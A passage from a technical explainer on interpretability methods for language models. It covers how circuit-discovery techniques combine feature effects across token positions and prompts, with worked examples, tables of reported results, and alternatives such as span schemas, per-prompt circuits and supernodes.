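Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Ablating randomly chosen features made no difference, but many of those features were probably inactive anyway, since only 12 to 45 per cent of each SAE's features were active even once in a test on 512 tokens. The comparison between the human-chosen features and those chosen by balanced labels is not fully independent either, because both sets of 55 came from the same 67-feature circuit and must share at least 43 features. The two sets differ in worst-group accuracy, which was 13 points higher for the human-chosen set.

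The summed score narrowed the SAEs' features, tens of thousands in each, to a list of 67 before anyone examined individual features. The researchers wanted to remove more than four fifths of those 67.

The method also depends on features that people can interpret. On the interpretability ratings also used for the agreement circuit, the 30 strongest features for the biography task averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the corresponding neurons. The researchers abandoned a neuron version of SHIFT because they couldn't tell which neurons to remove. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose the neurons, the result was much worse than with features.

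On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the circuit had 46 features, and the researchers ablated 43. The classifier's match with gender fell from 81.9 to 51.5 per cent, but its accuracy for profession reached only 76.0 per cent overall and 50.0 per cent for the worst group. Both figures were well below the concept bottleneck's 90.2 and 86.7 per cent. Retraining raised the SHIFT figures to 95.0 and 92.9 per cent, so the ablation had removed gender but also disrupted signals that the classifier used for profession.

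### Why the sum suits this task

Gendered words can occur anywhere in a biography, and the ablation removes a feature wherever it is active. The researchers therefore needed to know how much the classifier's loss would change if a feature were removed from the whole text, rather than at a particular token.

The classifier's averaging step helps as well. Let w be the weights of the logistic regression, $v_i$ the direction of a feature in the layer that the classifier reads, and T the number of tokens. The feature contributes

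$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(w \cdot v_i)$$

to the log-odds. This is a plain sum over positions, so for the log-odds there are no interactions at all. The division by T also makes the contribution depend on the average activation per token instead of the number of tokens, so a long biography doesn't get a large score merely for being long. Two sources of error remain. The loss is a curved function of the log-odds, as in the pronoun example, and features in earlier layers pass through further attention and MLP layers before the classifier reads them.

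These errors affect which features entered the circuit but not the accuracies in the table, which come from actually carrying out the ablation. Summing over positions identified features worth ablating, but Marks and colleagues didn't repeat SHIFT with a different way of combining positions, so the results don't show whether another score would have identified them better.

### When opposite effects cancel

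A score that suits an edit can be a poor guide to how the model works. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", and let m be −log P("Mary"). Suppose that a "John" feature is active at both mentions of the name, with these invented effects:

- At the first "John", zeroing the feature changes m by −0.30. This mention makes John a possible answer, so removing it helps the model choose "Mary".
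- At the second "John", zeroing the feature changes m by +0.28. This mention identifies John as the giver, so removing it makes "Mary" less likely.

The feature's effects at the two positions have opposite signs and sum to −0.02. A threshold of 0.1 therefore excludes the feature from the circuit, although each effect is nearly three times the threshold in magnitude. A position-aligned circuit would keep both nodes.

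The summed effect of −0.02 may predict the result of an all-position edit quite accurately. Removing every trace of "John" removes both the wrong answer and the evidence against it, so the model's preference could end up about where it started. But the circuit is missing part of the mechanism, because the model uses the feature twice and for different purposes.

Sometimes the cancellation accurately describes the computation. Raising the attention score of one source token takes weight away from the others. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens, with values 1 and 0, and a feature adds 2 to both attention scores. Removing the feature at the first token lowers the head's output by 0.38, and removing it at the second raises the output by 0.38. Removing it at both changes nothing, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. The feature therefore has no influence on where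 the head attends, although the single-position ablations make it look important.

A summed score near zero may mean that the feature does nothing, that it has two opposite roles, or that it shifts all the attention scores equally, and the sum alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

### When many small effects add up

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature is active at 40 tokens of a 400-token text, with an effect of 0.004 at each. The sum is 0.16, so the feature is included in the circuit. If the text were half as long and the feature were active at 20 tokens with the same effect at each, the sum would be 0.08 and the feature would be left out. A feature with a single effect of 0.09 at the most important token in the text would also be left out.

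The summed score splits into two factors:

$$S_i = \bar{k}_i \cdot \bar{e}_i$$

Here $\bar{k}_i$ is the average number of tokens per prompt at which the feature is active, and $\bar{e}_i$ is its average effect per active token. If $\bar{e}_i$ stays the same, doubling the length of the texts doubles the score. A threshold of 0.1 is therefore a different standard for short sentences than for long documents, and the numbers of nodes in the two circuits aren't directly comparable.

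Longer texts don't always inflate the score, because the effect per token may shrink as the number of tokens grows. The biography classifier averages over tokens, so each token has less weight in a longer text. An attention head can have a similar effect when it spreads its fixed total weight over more tokens. How much the smaller effect per token offsets the larger number of tokens depends on the model and the feature.

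When a dataset's texts differ in length, one long prompt can also push a feature over the threshold. Every prompt has the same weight in the average, but a long prompt's sum can have many more terms. If a feature is inactive in nine prompts and active at 300 tokens of a tenth, with an effect of 0.004 at each, its average effect is 1.2 / 10 = 0.12, which passes the threshold.

Whether this is an error again depends on how the circuit will be used. If the estimates hold, removing the feature with 40 small effects would change m by 0.16, so a researcher who plans to ablate features should want it in the circuit. But including it would mislead a reader who takes the circuit for a list of decisive steps, because the feature has no decisive effect at any of the 40 tokens.

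### Other ways to combine positions

Instead of summing a feature's effects over positions, one could average them, take the largest absolute effect, or add up the absolute values. The table applies all four scores to the "John" feature in a 14-token prompt and to the feature with 40 small effects in a 400-token text. It shows the size of each score without its sign.

| Score | "John" feature | Feature with 40 small effects | Kept at threshold 0.1 |
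|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.02 | 0.16 | Only the feature with small effects |
| Mean over positions | 0.0014 | 0.0004 | Neither |
| Largest absolute effect | 0.30 | 0.004 | Only the "John" feature |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.58 | 0.16 | Both |

The mean over positions estimates the effect of removing the feature at one randomly chosen token. Because it is the sum divided by the prompt's length, it requires a much lower threshold than 0.1, and effects of opposite sign still cancel. It ranks features in the same order as the sum within a single prompt, and differs only across prompts, where it keeps long texts from dominating. It also dilutes isolated effects. If the only effect in a 400-token text is 0.30, the mean is 0.00075.

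Taking the largest absolute effect keeps only the effect at the token where the feature matters most. This would suit a search for decisive steps, and effects at other tokens can't cancel it. But it discards influence spread over many tokens, which makes it risky for a task like biography classification. The biography classifier averages over tokens, which limits each pronoun's share of the result, so a gender feature could have a large total effect without a large effect at any one token.

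Adding absolute values keeps both features in the table because positive and negative effects can't cancel. But the total still grows with length, and noise can make a feature look important. If the estimates at 100 tokens are pure error of ±0.003 with random signs, the signed sum will typically be around 0.03, while the absolute values add up to 0.3. To first order, this score also equals the effect of zeroing the feature wherever that raises m and doubling its activation wherever zeroing would lower m, which few people would want to do.

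Haklay and colleagues measured how often such choices change the result. They used GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient of a gift, and scored the edges between model components such as attention heads and MLPs. To measure cancellation, they compared a ranking that summed absolute scores over all positions and prompts with one that summed signed scores over the positions in each prompt, then took the absolute value of each sum before combining prompts. To measure the influence of many small effects, they compared the first ranking with one that used only each edge's largest absolute score in each prompt. As a control, they applied the same score to different subsets of the data.

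| Edges compared | Differ because of cancellation | Control | Differ because of many small effects | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

About one in six of the highest-ranked edges therefore depended on how the scores were combined, several times more than changing the data would explain. The order of the edges also changed, and within the top 1 per cent the two rankings used to measure cancellation had a rank correlation of 0.760, compared with 0.985 in the control. More than four fifths of the top edges were the same under either score, so the choice of score matters most to readers interested in particular edges.

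These percentages may not carry over to sparse features. An attention head produces an output at every token, while a feature is active at few, so a feature usually has fewer terms that could cancel or accumulate. But the signed ranking of Haklay and colleagues takes absolute values once per prompt, whereas Marks and colleagues keep the signs until they have averaged over prompts. If a feature raises m in half the prompts and lowers it in the other half, its effects would cancel in the second method but not in the first.

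## What a summed edge hides about information moved between tokens

An edge has two positions, one where it starts and one where it ends. In a position-summed circuit, Marks and colleagues add its effects over both, so the edge from feature i to feature j gets a single score for the whole dataset:

$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T_n}\,\sum_{s=1}^{t} \hat{IE}\big((i,s)\to(j,t);\, x^{(n)}\big)$$

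Here s is the source position and t is the target position. The inner sum stops at t because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A prompt of T tokens has T(T+1)/2 source-target pairs, so the sum has 15 terms for 5 tokens and 5,050 for 100. Only 5 of the 15 terms, and 100 of the 5,050, have the same source and target position.

Many of these terms are zero because a feature is active at few tokens. If feature i is active at four tokens of a single prompt and feature j at three, at most 12 terms are nonzero. But the reader sees only their total, which doesn't show whether the effect occurred within a token or between tokens, which tokens it connected, or how far apart they were. When two edges form a chain, the reader also can't tell whether the first ended at the token where the second began.

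We can recover a little of this information from the node types. Only edges into attention-output nodes can connect different tokens, so for all other edges the double sum reduces to a single sum over t. An edge into an attention-output node can combine transfers over many distances with effects within a single token, because a head can also attend to the destination token itself.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give a formula that shows where position enters such an edge. For two features in adjacent layers, with directions $v_i$ and $v_j$, the contribution of attention head h is

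$$f_{i,s}\, f_{j,t}\,\big(v_j^\top W_O^h W_V^h v_i\big)\, A^h_{ts}$$

This measures influence on feature j rather than on the metric m, but summing it over positions has a similar result:

$$\big(v_j^\top W_O^h W_V^h v_i\big)\,\sum_{t}\sum_{s \le t} f_{i,s}\, f_{j,t}\, A^h_{ts}$$

The bracket depends only on trained weights. Everything specific to the prompt is inside the double sum, which can have the same value for very different patterns of activation and attention. Suppose each feature has an activation of 1 wherever it is active. In one prompt, feature i is active at token 1 and feature j at token 100, and the head's attention at token 100 goes entirely to token 1. The double sum is 1. In another prompt, both features are active at the same ten tokens. At each of these, the head puts a tenth of its attention on the token itself and the rest on tokens where feature i is inactive. The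 double sum is again 1, although the head moves information across 99 tokens in the first prompt and moves none from feature i at one token to feature j at another in the second.

### Paths that no prompt contains

Readers usually want to follow a circuit along several edges, and in a summed graph this can lead them along paths that don't exist. Take the prompt "Dr Lee paid Anna because", with one token per word, and let m be the log-probability that the next word is "he" or "she". Suppose the model uses these four edges:

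| Edge | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| "title" → "person's name" | Dr | Lee |
| "payment verb" → "person's name" | paid | Anna |
| "person's name" → "subject is a person" | Lee | because |
| "person's name" → "object is a person" | Anna | because |

Different attention heads carry the third and fourth edges, and both edges feed features that make a pronoun more likely. With token positions, the graph has two separate chains, one from "Dr" through "Lee" to "subject is a person" and the other from "paid" through "Anna" to "object is a person".

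In the summed graph, "person's name" is one node with two incoming and two outgoing edges, so a reader can trace four paths, including two that summing introduced. One of these connects the title "Dr" to a conclusion about Anna. The other runs from the payment verb to "subject is a person", which would require information to move backwards from "paid" to "Lee", and that is impossible in this architecture. If every prompt in the dataset has this form, neither path occurs in any of them, even though all four edges are real and could have accurate scores.

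The algebra shows where the extra paths come from. Let $a_{us}$ be the rate at which the middle feature at position u responds to the first feature at position s, and let $b_{tu}$ be the rate at which the last feature at position t responds to the middle one at u. The influence that actually passes through the middle feature is

$$\sum_{s \le u \le t} b_{tu}\, a_{us}$$

A reader who combines the two summed edges instead gets

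$$\Big(\sum_{u' \le t} b_{tu'}\Big)\Big(\sum_{s \le u} a_{us}\Big)$$

which includes every combination in which the first edge ends at one token and the second starts at another. For 5 tokens, there are 225 combinations of terms, and the two edges meet in only 35 of them. For 100 tokens, they meet in fewer than 1 per cent. The actual risk depends on how often the middle feature is active. If it is active at only one token of a prompt, the edges have to meet there, and no false path of this kind can arise within that prompt.

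Averaging over prompts can produce false paths too, even in a position-aligned circuit, if the first edge comes from one prompt and the second from another. Summing over positions adds false paths in which both edges come from the same prompt.

### Induction with and without positions

In induction, a model continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Kamath and colleagues traced an example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the first "Aunt" is token 5, "Sally" is token 6 and the second "Aunt" is token 14.

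The researchers found two transfers between tokens. In the first, "Aunt" features at token 5 activate "last token was Aunt" features at token 6. Most of the many edges between these two tokens serve this same function, and nearly all the strong ones run through the same group of heads. In the second transfer, another small group of heads carries information from "Sally" features at token 6 to "say Sally" features at token 14, which raise the probability of "Sally". The first transfer matters because the heads in the second attend to names, particularly those of aunts and uncles.

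A simplified graph with positions has five steps:

| Step | From | To | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Aunt" → "last token was Aunt" | token 5 | token 6 | 1 |
| 2. "last token was Aunt" → "say Sally" | token 6 | token 14 | 8 |
| 3. "Sally" → "say Sally" | token 6 | token 14 | 8 |
| 4. "Aunt" → "say Sally" | token 14 | token 14 | 0 |
| 5. "say Sally" → output | token 14 | token 14 | 0 |

Step 3 supplies the word itself. Steps 2 and 4 help direct attention from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", and they appear as edges only if the gradients pass through the attention weights, as they do in the method of Marks and colleagues.

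Summing over positions keeps all five edges but merges the two occurrences of "Aunt" into one node, so the graph no longer shows the repetition that makes this induction. Steps 1 and 4 now start from the same node, although one begins at the earlier "Aunt" and the other at the later one. Steps 2 and 3 no longer show a jump of eight tokens. A similar graph could describe a model that had memorised "Aunt Sally" as a phrase during training and got some extra support from any mention of Sally.

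For this one prompt, a careful reader could recover much of the lost information. "Sally" occurs only once, so the position of its features is known, and the description "last token was Aunt" places "Aunt" one token earlier. This is harder when a text mentions both Aunt Sally and Aunt May. The "last token was Aunt" feature is then active at both names, and the summed edge from "Aunt" doesn't show whether each name received this information from the title directly before it. Kamath and colleagues expect a name to attend to the most recent title, but leave the question for future work. A graph with positions would at least show which title the information came from.

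### Circuits for behaviours found in ordinary text

Marks and colleagues built summed circuits for thousands of behaviours, which they found using contexts from The Pile, a large text corpus. They kept contexts where Pythia-70M gave the correct next token a probability above about 90 or 74 per cent, depending on the experiment. They excluded plain induction, where the model only has to continue a repeated sequence, because the model does this so well that such examples are common among its confident predictions. They then clustered the remaining contexts by the model's activations, its gradients or both, and built a circuit for each cluster with zero-ablation and m = −log P of the actual next token.

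Cluster 382 consists of sequences that count upwards. In its circuit, early features detect particular number tokens, such as "3", and later ones represent the number more generally, including forms like "iii" and "Three". General succession features in the attention output of layer 3 increment many different numbers and letters. Other features perform narrow induction. When the string before a "3" occurs again, as in "A3…A", they copy information from the "3". The two kinds combine in layer 5, where the most active feature promotes "4" in lists such as "Chapter 1… Chapter 2… Chapter 3… Chapter".

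The pattern "A3…A" describes positions. The researchers found it by inspecting the texts on which a feature is active, and couldn't have found it from the summed edges. By the final "Chapter", the text contains three numbers that each follow the same word, and the model has to continue from the 3 rather than the 1 or the 2. To explain this choice, a graph would have to show which earlier tokens the final "Chapter" received information from, but a summed edge into an attention feature adds up all such transfers, at every token of every text in the cluster. The proposed combination also requires the succession and induction features to contribute at the same token. Their descriptions make this plausible, but the summed edges can't confirm it.

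In cluster 475, the next token is "to" before a verb. The circuit begins with features for verbs such as "remember" and "require", which often take an infinitive, and then divides into two mechanisms:

- One detects verbs, participles and adjectives that "to" can follow immediately, as in "They were excited to".
- The other detects objects that can stand between a verb and "to", as in "They asked us to".

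Marks and colleagues report that both mechanisms influence the output in layer 5 "without fully intersecting", although the cluster had looked like a single behaviour.

The two mechanisms also differ in what they require of attention. In "They were excited to", the word that permits an infinitive is the last one before "to", so the model could in principle make the prediction from features at that token. In "They asked us to", the last word before "to" is "us", so any information about "asked" has to move forward one token. The feature descriptions suggest this difference, but the summed graph doesn't show the transfer. The graph also gives little basis for interpreting the features the mechanisms share. A shared feature could do the same job in each, or it could act at the last token in some texts and one token earlier in others.

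In both clusters, the information about position came from the feature descriptions. This works only for circuits that somebody has annotated, and the researchers published most of their thousands of circuits without labels. Human descriptions may also omit the relevant detail. When Marks and colleagues collected interpretability ratings, they noticed that annotators often described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical context, such as "plural nouns". A reader could not recover where the information went from a label like "verbs" or "numbers". The researchers call evaluating these clusters and circuits an important open problem.

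### A measured cost of ignoring positions

Haklay and colleagues compared circuits with and without positions in GPT-2 small. The prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. In the counterfactual prompts, the first year ends in "01". The metric is the difference in probability between valid and invalid endings. All the prompts have the same 12-token structure, so effects at the same position can be compared directly.

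The baseline was edge attribution patching, which applies the linear approximation from attribution patching to edges between model components. It gives each edge one score for all positions, so the circuit must include the edge everywhere or nowhere. The researchers compared this with their own variant, position-aware edge attribution patching, which scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges between positions. To score one of these, they replace a single value, key or query vector with its counterfactual version and recompute the output z of the head. They then multiply the change by the gradient of the metric:

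$$\hat{IE} = (z^{*} - z)^\top \nabla_{z}\, m$$

For queries, the replacement affects only the match with one chosen key. Each head therefore has three edges for every pair of positions, or 234 for a 12-token prompt.

They used 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to test them, keeping only prompts that the full model completed correctly. One test divided the circuit's score on the metric by the full model's score. The other, which they call hard faithfulness, checked whether the circuit and the full model predicted the same token. The position-aware circuits were similarly faithful with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

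Some of this reduction comes from the finer units. If an edge matters at only one of 12 positions, a circuit without positions has to include 11 unnecessary copies of it, and a connection between tokens can add many more. The new method separated positions and also added edges between them, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of summing alone. It does show that, for this task, most of the position-specific connections in the larger circuits were unnecessary.

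The units were attention heads and MLPs, so the result extends to sparse features only by argument. The argument about size is weaker for features, because including a feature at tokens where it is inactive adds nothing to the circuit. But the loss of routes follows from the double sum, whatever the units are. Someone could test either point for features by comparing a position-aligned and a position-summed circuit built from the same templatic prompts. Marks and colleagues didn't use both methods on the same data.

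The faithfulness scores that Marks and colleagues report can't show whether a circuit's edges are right either. Haklay and colleagues point out that the tests ablated nodes but never edges. A circuit could pass them with all the right features and misleading connections between those features.

### When the route is not the question

A researcher may not need this information. To first order, a summed edge still estimates how much of feature i's effect on the output passes directly through feature j when the researcher removes i from the whole text. This is enough to find out whether a model's prediction of "nurse" depends on pronouns, wherever they occur. The discovery that cluster 475 combines two ways of predicting "to" is also useful even if the researcher doesn't know which tokens are involved.

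The same is true of edits applied at every token. In SHIFT, the researchers inspected features one at a time and ablated the rejected ones at every token, so a false path in the graph would not have changed which features they removed.

Researchers need token positions when an edit should apply to only part of a text. A biography might mention both a professor and her husband, and a researcher might want to remove information about her gender while leaving his intact. If the same gender features are active in both places, a summed circuit provides no way to separate them. Summed circuits are also poor at explaining behaviours in which the model finds information at one token and uses it at another. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a list of relevant concepts would contain "Aunt" and "Sally", which anyone could have guessed from the prompt, but it would not explain how the second "Aunt" led the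 model back to the word that followed the first.

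## Combining prompts without summing over every position

Position-aligned circuits need prompts that match token for token, but summing over positions loses the routes between tokens. Researchers have tried several compromises. Some merge only a subset of the positions in a prompt, and others build a graph for each prompt before combining the prompts.

### Spans with a shared role

Haklay and colleagues replace token numbers with a schema, which divides every prompt in a dataset into the same ordered list of labelled spans. Each span covers consecutive tokens, and each token belongs to exactly one span. Their own schema for the gift task divides the 14 tokens of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into nine spans. Each name has its own span. The phrase "to the store," is also a single span, so a longer phrase such as "to the old railway station," could take its place.

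The method first scores every edge between individual tokens. It then adds up the edges that connect the same two components and the same two spans, and averages the totals over prompts:

$$g(u_\sigma \to v_\rho) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\,\sum_{s \in \sigma_n}\,\sum_{t \in \rho_n} g\big(u_s \to v_t;\, x^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $\sigma_n$ is the set of tokens that span σ covers in prompt n, and $\rho_n$ is the same for span ρ. The formula gives the position-aligned average if every span has one token, and the full sum if one span covers the whole prompt. The nine spans of the gift prompt leave 45 possible source-target pairs, compared with 105 for the 14 tokens. Opposite effects can still cancel, and small ones can still add up, but only between tokens that share a span. The circuit also omits transfers within a span, so if "Black Plague" is one span, it can't show what "Plague" received from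 "Black".

The researchers build the circuit by starting from the output at the last token and repeatedly adding the strongest edge that leads into a node already included. To test it, they translate it back to individual tokens, replacing each edge between two spans with all the token-level edges it represents. The circuit's size therefore differs between prompts, and they report the average.

Writing a schema takes knowledge of both the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do it. They gave it three groups of five prompts, had it propose a schema for each group, and then had it combine the three proposals into one. It next applied this schema to the 15 prompts, and the process started again if it failed on 20 per cent or more of them. In a second version, Claude also received a mask that marked the tokens with the most influence on the model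 under study. The influence of token t is

$$s(t) = \|e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} m\|$$

where $e_t$ is the token's embedding. After a softmax over the n tokens of a prompt, the mask marks those with a share above 1/n. The instructions told Claude to give a token its own span if the mask marked it in many prompts.

The researchers tested the schemas on three tasks, again using 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 to evaluate it. GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B both did the gift task, and GPT-2 small also did the year-completion task. Only Llama-3-8B did the third task, which tested how it interprets pronouns. In one prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to say who "she" is. The right answer is "doctor", but the model gave the stereotyped answer, here "nurse", on about 65 per cent of such prompts. The researchers kept only these cases to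 find the components behind the bias.

For the gift task, the full graphs average about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 26 million in Llama-3-8B, and for the pronoun task about 34 million. Haklay and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size, from roughly 30 to 130,000 edges in GPT-2 small. On all three tasks, circuits with spans matched the full model's predictions at much smaller sizes than circuits without positions.

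Schemas written with the mask gave circuits about as faithful as schemas written by people. On the year-completion task, Claude put all four digits of the first year into one span when it had no mask. The human and masked schemas both separated the century from the last two digits, which the answer has to exceed. The unmasked schema did worse for small circuits on this task but better for large ones. On the pronoun task, the human schema seemed to find important components earlier. Some of the smaller circuits for this task often gave the right answer, although the full model gave the stereotyped one on every prompt in the set. The researchers suggest that the circuits contain components that support both answers.

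The machine-made schemas were less reliable than the final scores suggest. Haklay and colleagues ran the procedure three times for each combination of task, model and method, and used the run with the most valid results. They counted a run as successful if Claude assigned every token and put the spans in the right order in at least 90 per cent of the prompts. Of the 42 runs, 28 met this standard, and the worst reached 48 per cent. In the selected runs, Claude's division agreed with a person's for 82 to 100 per cent of the spans. Llama-3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o did not meet the researchers' standard.

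A more basic limit is that the spans must appear in the same order in every prompt. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the recipient, Mary, is named second instead of first. The researchers had to treat the two orders as separate datasets, because the only schema that fits both puts the two names in one span, which mixes the signals the task depends on.

### What spans would require for features

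The nodes in these circuits are attention heads and MLPs, but the same pooling would work for sparse features. Each node would be a feature in a span, with the score

$$S_{i,\sigma} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\,\sum_{t \in \sigma_n} \hat{IE}\big(m;\, f_{i,t};\, x^{(n)}\big)$$

The builder would need to divide every prompt into labelled spans and choose a suitable value for ablated features. Averages for each token position don't exist when spans differ in length, so the builder would have to use one average per span or set features to zero. If the prompts come in pairs, the two prompts in each pair would also have to match token by token, because the estimate compares a feature's values at the same token in both. Merging tokens would probably do less harm than it does for attention heads, because a feature is inactive on most of a span's tokens and contributes nothing there.

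Haklay and colleagues discuss two feature-based methods that keep token positions, but neither pools over spans of varying length. Marks and colleagues kept positions only for fully aligned templates. Ge and colleagues (2024) combined SAEs, transcoders and token positions, but evaluated the result on only a few examples. The Pythia-1B study of verb agreement came close to pooling over spans, using neurons, but it chose a single token for each role. Spans would not help with biographies, because the parts of a biography have no fixed order.

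### Separate graphs, grouped afterwards

The alternatives so far average effects without first checking whether the model handles all the prompts in the same way. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) build a circuit for each prompt and then compare the circuits.

Their method, ACC++, traces why attention heads attend where they do. It begins with the components that directly affect the answer. For each relevant head, it splits the outputs of earlier components into pieces along directions that the head's query-key weights are sensitive to. It then removes the most influential pieces one by one until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces, which the researchers call signals, become the edges of the graph, and the procedure repeats for the heads that produced them. ACC++ needs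 only one forward pass and no patch prompt.

For the gift task, Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced a circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly, and represented each circuit as a set of edges labelled with their directions. The distance between two circuits A and B is

$$d(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

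Two circuits with 150 edges each, 100 of them shared, have 200 distinct edges in total and a distance of 0.5. A clustering algorithm then groups circuits that lie close together.

The sets record which component affected which head, and along which direction, but not at which tokens. Prompts of different lengths can therefore be compared without alignment. Each prompt's graph still has its token positions, so a reader can return to it to follow a transfer.

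| Model | Average circuit for the task | How the circuits group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85 nodes, 154 edges | Two clusters, one for each name order |
| Pythia-160M | 76 nodes, 147 edges | Many smaller clusters, by wording |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87 nodes, 215 edges | No clean division by order or wording |

The researchers conclude that there are "distinct circuit families rather than a single universal IOI circuit". IOI (indirect object identification) is the usual name for the gift task.

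The representative of a family is the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others, rather than an average of them, so it is a circuit that the method traced on an actual prompt. In GPT-2 small, both representatives contain head 9 of layer 9, which copies the recipient's name to the output, but different signals direct its attention. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and head 9 attends to the name with this mark. When the recipient comes first, this mark would pick out the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

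A language model wrote these descriptions after examining texts where each signal is strong, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. In a larger test, a second language model judged whether such descriptions separated the relevant texts from random ones. By this standard, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 31 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

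Pythia-160M uses different circuits for two wordings that look interchangeable to a person writing a dataset. "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station, Jack gave a snack to" contains "to" twice, and the model uses an additional step to mark the second one as the word that introduces the recipient. A version with "working at the store" has only one "to" and doesn't need this step.

The differences were clearer when the researchers compared signals than when they compared only the heads and MLPs in each circuit. They found a similar result with 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same components for all four languages, but its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language.

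### What separate circuits mean for an average

Suppose half the prompts in a dataset use one name order and half use the other, and the node and edge thresholds are both 0.1. An edge with an effect of 0.16 in one order and none in the other averages 0.08, so the circuit omits it, although it matters in half the prompts. An edge with an effect of 0.3 in only one order averages 0.15 and is included. The circuit can therefore combine edges from the mechanisms for both orders, even if no prompt uses both mechanisms.

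Keeping token positions separate doesn't solve this. Prompts with the two name orders have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up, but the second token is the recipient in one and the giver in the other. Matching the names by role would fix that error, but the average would still mix two ways of finding the recipient.

Averaging separately for each name order would avoid most of the mixing in GPT-2 small. Pythia-160M would need a finer division by wording, and neither division would be enough for Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues also grouped texts before averaging, but they grouped them using activations and gradients, which doesn't guarantee that each group has one circuit.

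The evidence from Franco and colleagues has limits when applied to feature circuits. Their edges measure what causes a head's attention, not how much each feature changes the output, and their graphs don't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. Counting shared edges can also exaggerate differences between prompts, because an edge just above the threshold in one prompt and just below it in another counts as a complete mismatch. But random errors of this kind would not produce clusters that match the prompts' name order or wording, since the clustering algorithm received neither.

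### Grouping nodes by hand

The graph for a single prompt can also have too many nodes to read. Ameisen and colleagues report that an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning, so they combine nodes with related roles into supernodes. The nodes in a supernode can come from different features, different token positions or both.

A small 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features active at "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one unit. The simplified graph then has a path from each of the three relevant words to features that promote its first letter, and from there to "DAG".

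How researchers group features depends on the prompt and on the mechanism they want to show. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. The second condition avoids the cancellation that can occur when a circuit sums a feature's effects over all positions.

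Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering the features' decoder vectors or the graph's connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. They also label features largely by hand because they found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

The simplification can hide some of the computation. In "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model needs to combine the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" into one person before it can retrieve "basketball". Ameisen and colleagues think a complex set of mechanisms does this, but they group the features involved into a single supernode in their diagram. The supernode also contains features for other celebrities and some that respond to unrelated things, including one that is more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

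The researchers check supernodes by reversing the activations of all their features at once and measuring the effect on other groups. Reversing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group that promotes "DA", as the graph predicted. In the basketball prompt, suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly reduced support for the answer but had much less effect on the other group. These experiments test each group as a whole and would give much the same result if it contained a few irrelevant features, so they don't establish that it contains exactly the right features.

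Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge how coherent their groups are instead of measuring it. They also choose not to score how fully the simplified graphs explain the output, because these graphs omit necessary but uninteresting features such as "this is a math problem". They leave it to future work to measure how much information the simplification loses, and what kind.

Franco and colleagues later took a step towards automation. To draw their simplified circuits, they had Claude summarise the strongest paths using the traced graph and its automatic labels. This leaves less to read, but it selects paths rather than defining a general rule for merging nodes.

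Cross-layer transcoders already group features in a different way, merging layers but leaving token positions separate. With ordinary transcoders, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaces them with features in the first layer that write to many later layers. This merging can also hide real steps, such as Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other across layers.

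### Weights that hold across prompts

Ameisen and colleagues also describe connections between features across all contexts without first building a graph for each prompt. Their global weights rely on the part of one feature's influence on another that has the same strength per unit of activation in every prompt.

A source feature can influence a target feature in three ways. It can write to the residual stream at a token, where the target reads it directly. Attention heads can carry what it wrote, usually to another token. Or the influence can pass through other features on the way. Only the first of these, the direct path through the residual stream, depends on trained weights and the source's activation alone. For a source feature i in layer $\ell_i$ and a target feature j in a later layer $\ell_j$, its strength is the virtual weight

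$$V_{ij} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} W_{dec}^{i,\ell},\; W_{enc}^{j} \Big\rangle$$

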